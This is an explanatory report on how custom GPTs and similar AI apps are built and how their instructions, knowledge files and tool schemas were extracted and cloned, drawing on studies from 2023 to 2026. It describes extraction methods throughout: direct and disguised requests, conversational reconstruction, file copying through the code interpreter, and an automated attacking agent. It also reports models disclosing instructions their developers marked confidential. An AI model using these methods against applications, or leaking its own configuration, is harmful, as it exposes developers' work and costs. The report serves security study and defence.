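# Cloning of custom AI applications and compromise of their API connections

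## What a custom AI application is made of and who holds each part

A custom AI application is a general language model that a developer has configured for a particular purpose with written instructions, reference files and connections to outside services. The developer then offers it to other people. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, which runs inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three million custom GPTs have been created since their release in November 2023. A developer can build one without programming or training a model. The developer's stake is in the configuration and the accounts with outside services that the application uses.

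In the month of the release, Alex Polyakov, chief executive of the security firm Adversa AI, warned that both were at risk. WIRED reported his warning on 29 November 2023 under the headline "OpenAI's Custom Chatbots Are Leaking Their Secrets". According to *Towards Secure AI Week 48* (2023), Adversa AI's digest of that week's news, attackers could get a GPT's instructions and files with alarming ease, and might then duplicate whole GPTs and compromise the APIs connected to them. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program uses another's service. Polyakov repeated the point about copying in Gizmodo's *Be Careful What You Tell OpenAI's GPTs* (2023): "if someone can steal this it can essentially copy the GPT".

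Adversa AI sells AI security, so it had an interest in raising some alarm. Still, its claim about copying is easy to follow, since anyone can paste a stolen text into a new GPT. "Compromising" an API is vaguer. It could mean that a stranger runs up the developer's bill by chatting with the GPT, or that the stranger obtains the developer's secret key and can use the API without the GPT. Which of these is possible depends on where each part of an application is kept.

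### The parts of a custom GPT

*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divides a custom GPT into four parts that the developer can configure: instructions, knowledge, capabilities and Actions. The example here is an invented travel assistant. Its developer has written 900 words of instructions, uploaded a 40-page file of notes on airlines' baggage and rebooking rules, and connected a fare-search service that charges the developer $0.02 per call.

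The instructions, also known as the system prompt, are ordinary prose that sets out how the model should behave, such as how it should compare routes or when it should warn about a tight connection. Knowledge files are documents the model can consult while it answers. Capabilities are functions that OpenAI supplies and the developer switches on, such as web search, image generation and a code interpreter that runs Python programs. They contain nothing to steal, because a copyist can switch on the same functions.

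Actions are OpenAI's name for custom tools, which are functions that the model can ask the platform to run. Each Action calls an outside API and has two components, as OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains. One is a tool schema, which lists the server to call, its available operations and the parameters each operation accepts. Much of the schema is plain language for the model to read, and OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions* limit each endpoint description to 300 characters and each parameter description to 700. The other component is an authentication method, which the outside service uses to recognise legitimate calls.

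Few GPTs have Actions. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, crawled about 119,000 public GPTs in May 2024 and found knowledge files in 28.2% of them and Actions in 4.6%. The crawl relied mainly on unofficial directories, so the share among all GPTs may differ. Copying is therefore a concern for nearly every developer who hopes to profit from a GPT, while trouble with a connected API is a concern for perhaps one in twenty. Of the Actions found, 82.9% connected to a service on a different domain from the GPT vendor's. The sample includes a real counterpart to the travel assistant, "Ultimate Travel Planner", whose Action searches KAYAK for flights, hotels and cars.

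OpenAI's *GPT Action authentication* lists three authentication options for developers. The default is no authentication, which suits an API open to anyone. The second is an API key, a fixed secret string that the service issues to the developer. The developer pastes it into the GPT editor once, and OpenAI encrypts it for storage. Every user's calls then use that key, and the service bills the developer for all of them.

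With OAuth, the remaining choice, each user signs in to the service separately. When a message first requires the tool, ChatGPT shows the user a sign-in button. After the user signs in, the service issues a token, which OpenAI attaches to that user's later requests. The token has a scope, which limits what it permits, so an application can add an event to someone's calendar without holding that person's password. The developer of the travel assistant chose an API key because looking up fares requires no user account.

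API keys and OAuth tokens are both credentials: secrets that prove the right to use a service.

### One request, from the chat box to the fare service and back

When a user opens the travel assistant, ChatGPT loads its configuration, including the tool schema, into the model's context window, the running text from which the model generates its next words. The user might then ask for the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on a given day.

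1. The model reads the question together with everything else in the context, picks the fare search as the relevant tool, and writes the input for it: two airport codes and a date in JSON, a standard format for structured data.
2. ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the call, depending on the GPT's setup and the type of Action.
3. OpenAI's server takes the model's input, adds the developer's key, and sends the request to the fare service.
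4. The fare service checks the key, charges the developer $0.02 and returns a list of fares.
5. The list goes into the context, and the model writes an answer from it.

A single question can trigger several calls. In OpenAI's *Weather.gov example*, a forecast takes two calls, one to turn coordinates into a grid position and another to fetch the forecast for that position. A question from a traveller who could leave on any of seven days might trigger seven searches, costing the developer $0.14.

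The key is used only at step 3, after the model has chosen the call. OpenAI's *GPT Actions* describes the same order, in which the model chooses the call and generates the input, and the Action then executes the call with the outside service's authentication. OpenAI's documentation does not explicitly state that the model never receives the key. But nothing in this sequence requires the model to receive it, and the model cannot repeat a key that never enters its context.

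### What the model can repeat

The instructions, by contrast, sit in the same context as the user's messages, and the model can quote from any of it. A line such as "keep this text confidential" is only a request to the model and does not block disclosure. Prompt injection exploits this with input written to make a model follow the attacker's wishes instead of the developer's. An attacker can type this input into the chat or plant it in a web page that the model will read. Using it to get an application to disclose its instructions, files or tool schemas is usually called extraction.

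Passages from knowledge files enter the context when they are relevant to a question, which exposes the files piece by piece. According to Tao and colleagues, users can also download whole files when the developer has enabled the code interpreter. The code interpreter was enabled in 53.0% of the GPTs that Wu and colleagues crawled.

In 2024, people could get a GPT's tool schemas without persuading the model to reveal them. Wu and colleagues requested each GPT's manifest, a file that describes the GPT, from OpenAI's servers using only the public identifier in the GPT's link. The manifests of GPTs with Actions contained the schemas. For a knowledge file, the researchers could see a file type and an identifier but none of the content.

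The credential stays out of the context only if the developer stores it in the place the platform provides for it. If the developer pastes a key into the instructions, it becomes ordinary text that the model can repeat. Some developers also build tools that ask users for secrets in the chat. Of the GPTs with Actions, 9.1% included an Action that collected passwords, API keys or similar credentials, although OpenAI forbids this. Wu and colleagues give the example of Cax TaskPal, a task-management GPT that asked for a user name and password, supposedly for OAuth, even though OAuth is designed to make sharing them unnecessary.

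For the travel assistant, with the key in its proper place, the position is this:

| Part | In the travel assistant | Who stores it | Does it enter the model's context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 900 words | OpenAI | Yes |
| Knowledge file | 40 pages of notes | OpenAI | In passages, as questions require |
| Tool schema | Description of the fare search | OpenAI | Yes |
| API key | One key for all users | OpenAI, in encrypted form | No |
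| Fare data | Lives outside the application | The fare service | Only the results of each call |

### What an attacker may gain

An attacker can aim at the configuration, at the use of the API through the application, or at the credential itself.

With the 900 words and the 40 pages, a copyist can publish a clone, an application that reproduces another's function. The schema shows which fare service to sign up with but does not include the key, so the copyist has to pay for the clone's searches. The original developer sees no unusual charges and may notice nothing, especially since builders cannot read users' conversations with their GPTs, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. The developer loses business and whatever advantage the text gave.

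An attacker can use the API through the application without extracting anything. The attacker opens the travel assistant like any other user and keeps asking for fares, or manipulates the model into running searches that the developer never meant to offer. Ten thousand searches cost the developer $200. The approval prompt in step 2 is meant to protect users' data from the outside service, so it doesn't prevent this misuse, where the attacker is the user approving the calls. The attacker can use only the operations in the schema, at the pace of a chat, and only until the developer takes the application down.

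A stolen credential removes those limits. Whoever has the fare-search key can call the service from any computer and use every operation the key permits, including ones the schema leaves out. Suppose a chat session runs 100 searches an hour and a script with the key runs 50 a second. The chat would cost the developer $2 an hour, and the script would cost $3,600. The charges stop when the fare service revokes the key or cuts off the account, but revoking the key also disables the travel assistant until the developer installs a new key. With OAuth, a stolen token harms a user rather than the developer, because each token opens one user's account.

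An attacker who wants the API key will usually do better to target whoever stores it than the model. Such an attack doesn't fit well into Tao and colleagues' scheme, which classifies threats by whether the GPT, the user or both are malicious. Copying and overuse involve a malicious user and a benign GPT, but someone who breaks into the platform's credential store need not be a user or a developer. Where the key is stored also limits how far Polyakov's warning applies. A leaked configuration makes cloning easy and shows an attacker what the connected API can do, but it exposes the key only if someone has put the key in the wrong place.

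### Custom GPTs in late 2026 and their successors

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and their Actions. Personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create or publish GPTs, and creation in the affected Enterprise workspaces ended on October 26, 2026. Existing GPTs still work in late 2026, and owners with the right subscription and permissions can still edit the Actions. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement for December 11, 2026. The date is February 11, 2027 for workspaces with an approved deferral and for those under FedRAMP, the US government's cloud-security programme. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says the change affects all ChatGPT plans, though its detailed dates describe Enterprise workspaces.

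The replacement is the plugin, which adds functions to ordinary ChatGPT instead of setting up a separate chatbot. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes two main components, skills and MCP servers. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and, where useful, reference documents and scripts. An MCP server supplies the tools. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard that lets a model's host application find out what tools a server offers and call them.

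Instructions and reference files can move from a GPT to a plugin, but Actions do not transfer automatically. Developers will often have to rebuild them as supported connectors or MCP servers, as Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) notes.

Developers can also build a custom assistant into a website or product through OpenAI's API, in which case the developer's own server, not ChatGPT, supplies the instructions and runs the tools. OpenAI also offers the Agents SDK, a programming kit, and ChatGPT Workspace Agents. It lists both as options for users moving off Agent Builder, another of its products, which is scheduled to shut down on November 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Anthropic offers Skills for its model Claude. Info Data likens a Skill to a specialised operating manual, with instructions, examples, reference files and sometimes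 scripts.

In all of these, the model still has to read the instructions and tool descriptions, so extraction remains possible. Sometimes it is unnecessary, because anyone who receives a plugin as a ZIP file can read its instructions. The plugin's creator can download this file and send it to colleagues, according to *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre, ¿qué cambiará?* in the Peruvian newspaper Gestión.

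The credential, however, can move from OpenAI's database to a machine the developer runs if the developer of the travel assistant rebuilds the fare search as an MCP server. The developer can then monitor each request and limit how many are accepted, but must also keep intruders out of the machine.

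## Extraction of instructions and files from custom GPTs, 2023 to 2026

Polyakov warned in November 2023 of what attackers could do, and the first large test of how often they would succeed appeared the same month. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tried to extract the instructions of 216 custom GPTs. OpenAI had made 16 of them, and the other 200 came from an online directory of third-party GPTs. The researchers used simple requests and gave each attack up to three attempts, because a model's output is partly random and a request that fails once may succeed the next time. They obtained the instructions of 210 GPTs, or 97.2%. They also tried to extract uploaded files from 24 GPTs and succeeded with all of them.

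All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without the code interpreter. Yu and colleagues suspect that the six had instructions to refuse. One answered only "Error". Another asked for a valid description of a social media post, which suggests that its developer had told it to respond to nothing else. Such instructions did not always work, since some of the extracted texts explicitly banned sharing them.

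Only OpenAI and the developers had the original instructions, so the researchers who made the count could only judge whether an answer looked right. The same weakness recurs in later studies.

### What OpenAI's servers gave away without the model

Yu and colleagues could get information about a GPT before sending it any messages. An interface on OpenAI's servers supplied data about each GPT, and anyone who queried it directly got more than the web page displayed, including the names and sizes of uploaded files and the tool schemas. An attacker who knows a file's name can ask the GPT for that particular file, and a copyist can paste a schema unchanged into a new GPT. No wording in the instructions can prevent this kind of leak, because the data doesn't pass through the model.

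The researchers told OpenAI before they published, and by the time they wrote up the work, direct queries no longer returned these details. OpenAI had evidently fixed one interface without reviewing what the others sent out, because similar data kept turning up elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' crawl of May 2024 still found schemas in GPT manifests. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the metadata that the GPT Store's search returned for 651,022 GPTs on 17 July 2024. The metadata listed the identifier and type of each knowledge file, which the store's pages did not need to show. Between July and October 2024, Wei and colleagues collected 1,568 tool schemas by recording the traffic between their own browser and OpenAI's servers.

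### Four experts against a defensive prompt

A defensive prompt is text in a GPT's instructions meant to stop the model from disclosing them. Yu and colleagues tested this defense against skilled attackers by building four GPTs with a popular defensive prompt or a close variant. Two GPTs held the protected text in their instructions and two in an uploaded file, and one of each pair had the code interpreter. Four of the researchers, all experienced in attacking models, each had ten attempts to extract the text from each GPT. The table shows how many attempts each researcher needed.

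| Expert | Instructions, no code interpreter | Instructions, with code interpreter | File, no code interpreter | File, with code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Failed | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | Failed | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Yu and colleagues write in the main text that the experts got past the defence "in all the cases". Their table shows that three of the four experts failed on the GPT that kept the text in its instructions and had no code interpreter, and they acknowledge this in the appendix. The claim is true only in the weaker sense that, for each GPT, at least one expert got past the defence.

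Three of four practised attackers failed in ten attempts each against a GPT with a short defensive prompt and the code interpreter turned off. The fourth succeeded on the ninth attempt. The test covered only one GPT and a small number of attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying.

The file defence failed partly because it prohibited the model from sharing the attached file but did not cover the instructions. When an expert asked about the instructions, the GPT sometimes treated the file as part of them and disclosed it.

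### From hundreds of GPTs to thousands

In *A First Look at GPT Apps*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the 10,000 most-used GPTs in February 2024, of which 7,706 were still publicly accessible. A single direct request produced the instructions of 87.4% of them. Repeating the request, and then asking in three languages how to build an identical GPT, raised the share only to 89.8%. Only 81 of the 202 GPTs that used external APIs disclosed their tool details.

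From March to August, the researchers repeated the test each week on the 500 most popular GPTs, where the success rate was more than 10% lower. Some developers had started to protect their GPTs. Of the 196 GPTs that stayed in the weekly list for all 21 weeks, 36 disclosed their instructions at first and later stopped, while 110 disclosed them every time.

Wei and colleagues drew 10,000 GPTs with heavy, moderate and very little use from a list of 100,000. Their attacks were more persistent, with up to three phases per GPT and up to ten tries per phase. They moved on to the next phase only when the previous one had failed.

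In the first phase, the researchers openly asked GPTs for their instructions word for word. OpenAI puts the same sentence before every GPT's instructions, so the researchers' program could recognise a successful answer by looking for that sentence. In the second phase, they disguised the request as a harmless-looking task, such as translating or spell-checking the text above, and the model disclosed its instructions while doing it. Where the prepared requests failed, the researchers rewrote them by hand in response to each GPT's answers.

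In the third phase, Wei and colleagues stopped trying to obtain the text of the instructions and tried to reconstruct them instead. Over several turns, they asked the GPT what it did and how, then asked it to help write instructions for a chatbot with the same features. They judged the quality of the reconstruction by building a GPT from it and comparing that GPT's answers with the original's.

| Result | All 10,000 GPTs | Share of the 2,157 GPTs with defensive text |
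|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to an open request | 9,515 | 77.5% |
| Disclosed to a prepared disguised request | 161 | 7.5% |
| Disclosed after rewriting by hand | 217 | 10.1% |
| Reconstructed through conversation | 54 | 2.5% |
| Not obtained | 53 | 2.5% |

Wei and colleagues report that 98.8% of the GPTs disclosed their instructions in the first two phases, although the researchers' counts give 98.9%. They reconstructed the instructions of about half of the remaining 107 GPTs.

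Two later tests of custom GPTs had similar results. In *Unsafe by design?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) analysed 14,904 custom GPTs and found that 92.2% were vulnerable to leaking their instructions. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) describes attacks on the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the GPT Store, and these attacks also extracted instructions.

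The gap between the 90% and 99% success rates is probably due more to effort than to differences between the GPTs. Zhang and colleagues got nearly all their results from one or two direct requests, whereas Wei and colleagues kept trying and finished the most difficult cases by hand. Someone searching the store for anything worth copying would succeed about 90% of the time. The 99% figure is a better guide for a developer whose GPT is specifically targeted, because the attacker can spend time working on it by hand.

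### How repeated runs separate real instructions from invented ones

A language model can produce convincing instructions for a chatbot that has none, so a plausible answer is weak evidence that the real instructions were extracted. Most researchers who lack the original text therefore check whether the answers from repeated runs agree.

Suppose someone asks the travel assistant for its instructions in three different ways. If the model is copying from its context, all three answers will contain the same odd details, such as a warning about connections under 55 minutes. If the model is inventing something plausible, one answer may give 45 minutes, another an hour, and the third may not mention connections.

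One can measure how far to trust such agreement only where the true text is known. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) did this in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, using 11 base models (here, the general models on which applications run). They supplied the secret prompts themselves and set no defences. They counted a prompt as approximately recovered if at least 90% of its tokens (words or parts of words) appeared in the guess in the right order, which would be about 810 of the travel assistant's 900 words. They recovered 86.0% of the prompts from GPT-4 by this measure, and 63.3% by a stricter one that required every sentence to match exactly. The full attack on one prompt cost less than a dollar.

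They then trained a small classifier on 16,000 extractions. It used the other extractions from the same prompt to estimate how much of the true text a given extraction contained. On the models they plotted, more than 90% of its high-confidence estimates were correct, except on the small Alpaca-7B, where 80% were. Agreement between extractions is therefore good evidence that they match the true prompt, at least on undefended models.

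Wei and colleagues applied the idea to custom GPTs. They picked 500 of the GPTs that had revealed their instructions when asked openly, and extracted the instructions from each three times, using a different request each time. For 80.5% of them, the three versions scored above 0.9 out of 1 on measures of shared words, word order and meaning. In most of the other cases, the model had added OpenAI's text about its built-in tools to the developer's text, and had not made anything up.

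Repeated runs cannot reveal a passage that the model leaves out every time. Wei and colleagues noticed that some GPTs disclosed everything except their defensive text. For a 2024 revision of their paper, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and translated the answers back into English. The translations agreed with one another, but all of them lacked three sentences from a version of the prompt that had become public nine days earlier, and all had one sentence that was not in it. The researchers think it plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime, but a model that always skipped the same three sentences would produce much the same result.

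### Which defensive wording held longer

Defensive text stops some attackers who merely ask for a GPT's instructions. The counts in the table above imply that all 7,843 GPTs without defensive text disclosed their instructions to an open request. Of the 2,157 with defensive text, 77.5% did so and 22.5% did not, though most of that 22.5% disclosed their instructions to a disguised request. These percentages fit the counts only if Wei and colleagues treated all 107 GPTs that never disclosed their instructions as defended, although they never saw the original text of any of them.

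The defensive passages that failed first contained little more than an order never to reveal the instructions. Those that survived the open requests usually added a fixed reply and examples of the questions an attacker might ask. Those that held until the researchers started rewriting by hand also described behaviour that signals an extraction attempt, and some told the model to give the fixed reply to anything outside the GPT's subject. The defensive text got longer from one group to the next, although the instructions as a whole did not.

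Wei and colleagues formed these groups by outcome, which makes it hard to say that the wording caused the resistance. A developer who writes a long defence may differ in other ways from one who writes a single line. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison on four base models, using system prompts they wrote themselves and varying only the defence. They measured how close the extracted text was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.719 with no defence, 0.676 with a plain order not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a full description of known attacks and rules for answering them.

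As in the custom GPTs, describing the attacks worked better than a bare ban, but much of the meaning was still extracted on every model. On Claude Opus 4.5, the bare ban did not help, and the score rose slightly from 0.600 to 0.616.

This is partly because models do not follow their instructions reliably. Wei and colleagues found GPTs that disclosed their instructions in response to a request that those instructions quoted as forbidden. They suggest that randomness in word choice may be the cause. The order of the conversation also matters. Some strongly defended GPTs refused a direct attack, but the same attack worked after the researchers had first asked about something irrelevant.

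### Five ways to a knowledge file

The early results on file extraction are hard to reconcile. Yu and colleagues extracted files from all 24 GPTs they tested. A few months later, Zhang and colleagues obtained file names from 88% of the 2,638 GPTs that had files, but file contents from only 12.7%. They attributed the lower rate to unknown problems in OpenAI's backend.

Shen and colleagues found a flaw in the access control that OpenAI had put on the files. The control was meant to let only the developer download them, and a user who clicked on a download link got an error message. They also found four other ways to learn about a file, some of which did not require manipulating the model.

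Three of these routes used data that OpenAI's servers sent to the browser. The store's metadata revealed the type and number of a GPT's files, and a setup message at the start of each chat revealed their names and sizes. The worst leak occurred when a GPT searched its files, because the search results sent to the browser included the full content of the returned files. This leak affected 55.3% of the files in the 1,466 GPTs whose traffic the researchers recorded.

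Whether a file leaked in this way depended largely on its size. The search tool appeared to start with the smallest file and stop at about 100,000 tokens in total. The travel assistant's 40 pages of notes would come to perhaps 25,000 tokens, so any user who inspected the browser's traffic could probably have read the whole file.

The code interpreter was the weak point in the access control. Shen and colleagues tried to download the original files from 450 randomly chosen GPTs with knowledge files. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 GPTs that had the code interpreter enabled (95.95%) and none of the 154 that had it disabled.

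Code execution makes such a difference because it lets the model provide files as well as text. Without it, the model can only quote or summarise a file. When the developer switches the code interpreter on, the platform puts the original files in a folder that the model's Python programs can read. OpenAI's control blocked users from downloading those originals, but it allowed them to download files that a program had created during the chat, so that they could collect finished charts or spreadsheets. A program could therefore copy an original, and the user could download the copy because it counted as new output.

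This also partly explains why attackers in the 2023 expert test usually needed fewer attempts when the code interpreter was on. The interpreter helps even with extracting instructions, because the attacker can have the model run a calculation on the text it is supposed to hide.

Of the twelve GPTs with the code interpreter that did not leak their files, six had a technical fault that blocked all downloads and six had defensive text. In the metadata, Shen and colleagues counted 83,208 GPTs that combined knowledge files with the code interpreter. They estimated from the success rate that nearly 80,000 of these were vulnerable to this attack.

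The remaining route is to ask the model about its files in the chat, as most earlier researchers had done. Shen and colleagues could check the answers because they already had the true file names from the browser traffic. The answers had an accuracy of 0.842 with the code interpreter on and 0.654 with it off. Some left files out, and others listed files that did not exist. A study that counts every file name in a chat as a leak will therefore count too many, and Zhang and colleagues' 88% may be too high as a result.

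### Whose files they were

The extracted files often belonged to someone other than the developer. Two of the researchers read through 566 leaked PDFs and judged that 163 (28.80%) infringed copyright. They counted a file as infringing only if it carried an explicit notice against reproduction, and classed lecture slides and research papers as potentially legitimate, though many of those are also under copyright. The abstract gives 28.80% as the share of leaked files that are "copyrighted", which is a looser description than the criterion they used. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal documents of a listed company, and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000.

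In these cases the developer had probably uploaded material without permission, and the leak made it available to anyone who asked. From the publisher's point of view, the developer was the first to copy it. A developer in that position also has weak grounds to complain when someone extracts the file.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether defensive text can protect files. They took three passages from GPTs that had resisted extraction and tested each one alone and with three different sets of instructions. One passage worked perfectly alone but failed completely with all three sets. Another failed alone and worked with only one set. The best passage banned downloading and copying. No files leaked in three of its four tests, and a quarter of them leaked in the other. Each test involved only four files, so the results are rough, but they show that developers cannot assume a defence that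 worked in one GPT will work in another.

The platform's design mattered more. The researchers uploaded the same test files to bots on two other services. On Quora's Poe, users could open a "sources" window that showed the files' titles and contents. On FlowGPT, the researchers found no leak in the data sent to the browser, and the bot refused every request. OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' report about its service.

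### What the tests of 2026 add

The large tests of custom GPTs described above used models from 2023 and 2024. The fullest evidence on newer models is *Just Ask*, dated January 2026 and revised in June. Most of it concerns base models, 41 of which Zheng and colleagues accessed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. None of the 41 was a custom GPT.

The attacker in this test was itself an AI agent. It had 14 techniques that take a single message and 14 that take a whole conversation, and up to 20 attempts per model. To choose the next technique, it gave each one a score:

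score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the technique's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of attempts across all techniques. The square-root term is larger for techniques with few trials. After ten attempts, a technique that has worked in three of five trials scores 1.56, while one that has failed in its only trial scores 2.15. The agent would therefore try the second technique again before settling on the one that seems to work.

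The agent succeeded on all 41 models by the researchers' criterion. It needed an average of 4.8 conversational turns for the 12 closed models, which users can reach only through a provider. It needed 2.4 for the 23 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 1.3 for six versions that members of the public had retrained. Simple requests were usually enough, and only eight models required a planned conversation.

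The 100% is not comparable to Wei and colleagues' 98.8%, because Zheng and colleagues counted a success when repeated extractions were similar enough in meaning, with an average similarity of at least 0.7. This similarity tracked accuracy closely in experiments where they knew the true prompt, but for most of the 41 models they had no true prompt to check against. Only 2% of the results were verbatim text, while 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules and 68% amounted to a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless.

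Another reason for doubt is that 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers attributed this to training data that contained other models' output, and they are probably right. But if a model's stated identity comes from its training data, its supposed instructions may too, and it will repeat them just as consistently. Some of the 41 "prompts" may therefore be models' general descriptions of themselves, which would be of little use to someone copying an application.

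A smaller part of the study bears on custom applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is a general model with long instructions and a set of helper agents. It disclosed its own 6,973 tokens of instructions in response to a plain request, then helped to extract those of its helpers. For one helper, the researchers compared the result with text that others had recovered from the software itself and found a similarity of 0.94. They also attacked Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, coding assistants whose source code is public, so they could compare the extracted text with the original. The similarity was 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI. Large companies built all three tools, but their structure is much closer to the travel assistant's than a bare model's is, and the researchers still recovered the substance of their instructions.

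A longer, more complex system prompt gives an application some protection against extraction. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), an existing attack became steadily less accurate across five levels of complexity, as the system prompts grew longer and had more parts. It was also less accurate when the service processed the model's output before showing it to the user. These results apply to one older attack and don't show how well a better one could do. Length would in any case give many custom GPTs little protection, since more than three-quarters of the popular ones in Zhang and colleagues' sample had instructions of under 2,000 words.

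## Copied applications in six app stores

Extracted instructions are useful to a copyist only if a GPT built from them behaves like the original. Wei and colleagues tested this, although their main aim was to check that the extracted text was genuine. They took 50 sets of instructions, apparently from the 217 they had obtained by rewriting their requests by hand, and built a new GPT from each, using the original's name and description. They then asked each original and its copy the same questions and scored how close the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

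A GPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so even a perfect copy would score below 1. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of answers from the same original. Those pairs averaged 0.825, while pairs with one answer from the original and one from its copy averaged 0.814. The scores typically varied by about 0.1, so with only 50 copies the gap may be due to chance. The wording differed a good deal in both kinds of pairs. On a measure of words shared in the same order, the original scored 0.253 against itself and 0.241 against the copy.

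Copies matched the originals less closely when the researchers had only reconstructed the instructions through conversation. These copies scored 0.768 for similarity in meaning, while the originals scored 0.808 against themselves. Vocabulary overlap fell further, from 0.375 to 0.271. Someone who never sees the original instructions can still build a similar application, but more of the detail is lost.

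These scores probably make the copies look better than they are. The original and the copy ran on the same base model, which supplies much of any answer, and Wei and colleagues did not report how plain ChatGPT would have scored on the same questions. All the questions were starters, the sample questions that a developer puts on the GPT's welcome page. A starter such as "Plan me a cheap weekend in Rome" would hardly show whether a copy of the travel assistant had kept its rule about connections under 55 minutes.

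The test also did not cover private data or paid APIs, which a copyist would have to obtain separately. In *My GPT is copycated with the same icon and description*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant argued that a GPT made only of instructions and files has no lasting advantage, because a rival could copy it without seeing the text. The participant said that only Actions add value that is hard to reproduce.

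### Counting copies by name and by text

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, searched for copies among 785,129 applications in six stores. The GPT Store accounted for 662,294 of them, and the rest came from FlowGPT, Poe, Coze, Cici and Character.AI. The researchers distinguished squatting, where an application uses a legitimate application's name or a slight variation of it, from cloning, where it reproduces what the legitimate application does and how it feels to use.

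To find squatters, the researchers took the 1,000 top-ranked GPTs from an unofficial directory and generated variants of each name with 14 rules, such as dropping punctuation, rearranging words, or adding "Pro" to "Canva". They then looked for applications with those names.

Many GPTs have generic names, so a builder can easily choose the same name as another GPT without having seen it. The researchers found 214 applications named "Prompt Engineer" and 154 named "Translator". When they removed the most common names, 654 of the 1,000 popular GPTs remained, with 2,871 suspected squatters. Their total for all six stores is 3,509.

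For clones, they compared the applications' public descriptions and, where they had them, the instructions. They began with exact matches. For instructions that were similar but not identical, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − d / L

Here d is the edit distance and L is the length of the longer text. If a copyist changes 20 characters in instructions of 500 characters, the similarity is 1 − 20/500 = 0.96. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.95, so the pair counts as a match. With 40 changes, the similarity falls to 0.92 and the pair does not count as a match. Instructions of this length match only if fewer than 25 characters are changed, and a copyist who rewords a few sentences will change more than that.

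The researchers' other method is meant to catch rewording. BERT, a language model, turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

If each text had only two numbers, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, above the threshold, which was again 0.95. This method could handle only short texts, so the researchers limited it to instructions of 50 to 512 characters. The travel assistant's instructions, at 900 words, would have been far too long.

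A score for meaning can also miss the best evidence of copying. Xie and colleagues give an example of three applications with nearly the same instructions, two of which contain the same typing error. Edit distance matched only those two, while BERT matched all three. The researchers present this as a strength of BERT, which it is for finding similar applications. But the shared typing error is stronger evidence of copying than the shared meaning, because two people can easily have the same idea for an application but are much less likely to make the same error when writing it down.

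### From similar text to theft

Xie and colleagues report 9,575 clones. Most of these had matching descriptions, as the counts for each store show.

| Store | Applications | With identical descriptions | With identical instructions | Compared by edit distance | Near-identical by edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 662,294 | 7,570 | 36 | 10,358 | 22 |
| FlowGPT | 34,271 | 944 | 784 | 23,906 | 1,396 |
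| Poe | 16,544 | 210 | 185 | 5,177 | 188 |
| Coze | 51,912 | 0 | 33 | 1,429 | 23 |
| Cici | 13,060 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Character.AI | 7,048 | 40 | 20 | 1,674 | 13 |

Identical descriptions appeared in 8,765 applications and identical instructions in 1,058, including 209 applications that had both. Counting those 209 once gives 9,614 applications. This is close to the total of 9,575 clones, which suggests that the total counts exact matches but not near-matches. About nine in ten clones matched only in their descriptions.

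Descriptions are public, so anyone can copy one without extracting anything. Two builders can also write the same short sentence independently, or one builder can publish several versions of a GPT. Xie and colleagues excluded applications by the same developer when they looked for squatters, but they describe no such step for clones. Across stores, they could recognise a developer only by an identical author name, so someone who published the same chatbot on Poe and FlowGPT under different names would look like two developers, one of whom had copied the other.

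Identical instructions are better evidence of copying, but only 36 applications in the GPT Store had them, or 0.01% of the total. That percentage is misleading because the store does not publish instructions, and the researchers had enough text to compare by edit distance for only 10,358 applications (1.6%). If the 36 came from that group, the rate was about 0.35%.

The researchers had comparable instructions for about 70% of the applications on FlowGPT, and far more of these matched. They collected their data by scraping the stores' pages, so someone copying an application could presumably have read the same instructions without attacking the model.

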